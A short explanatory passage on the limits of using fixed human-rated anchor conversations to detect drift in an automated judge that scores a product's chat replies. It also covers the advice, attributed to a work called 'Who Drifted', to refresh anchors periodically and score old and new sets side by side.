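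Anchors show whether the judge's scoring of the anchors has changed, but not whether the judge is accurate on conversations unlike them. Suppose all the anchors are short, polite exchanges, and users start having long, ironic conversations that the judge scores too low. The product's scores fall while the anchor scores stay the same, so the rule attributes the drop to the product even if its replies are as good as ever. The method can also miss a change in the judge that affects only one topic, because it pools anchors from all topics. Fixed human ratings don't help if people's idea of a good reply has changed.

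*Who Drifted* recommends refreshing the anchors periodically. For multi-turn transcripts, that means having people rate replies from recent conversations, including late turns, with the preceding messages in view. The operator should have the judge score both the old and new anchors for a while. If the judge still scores the old anchors as before but disagrees more with people on the new ones, the conversations have changed in ways the old anchors can't check.
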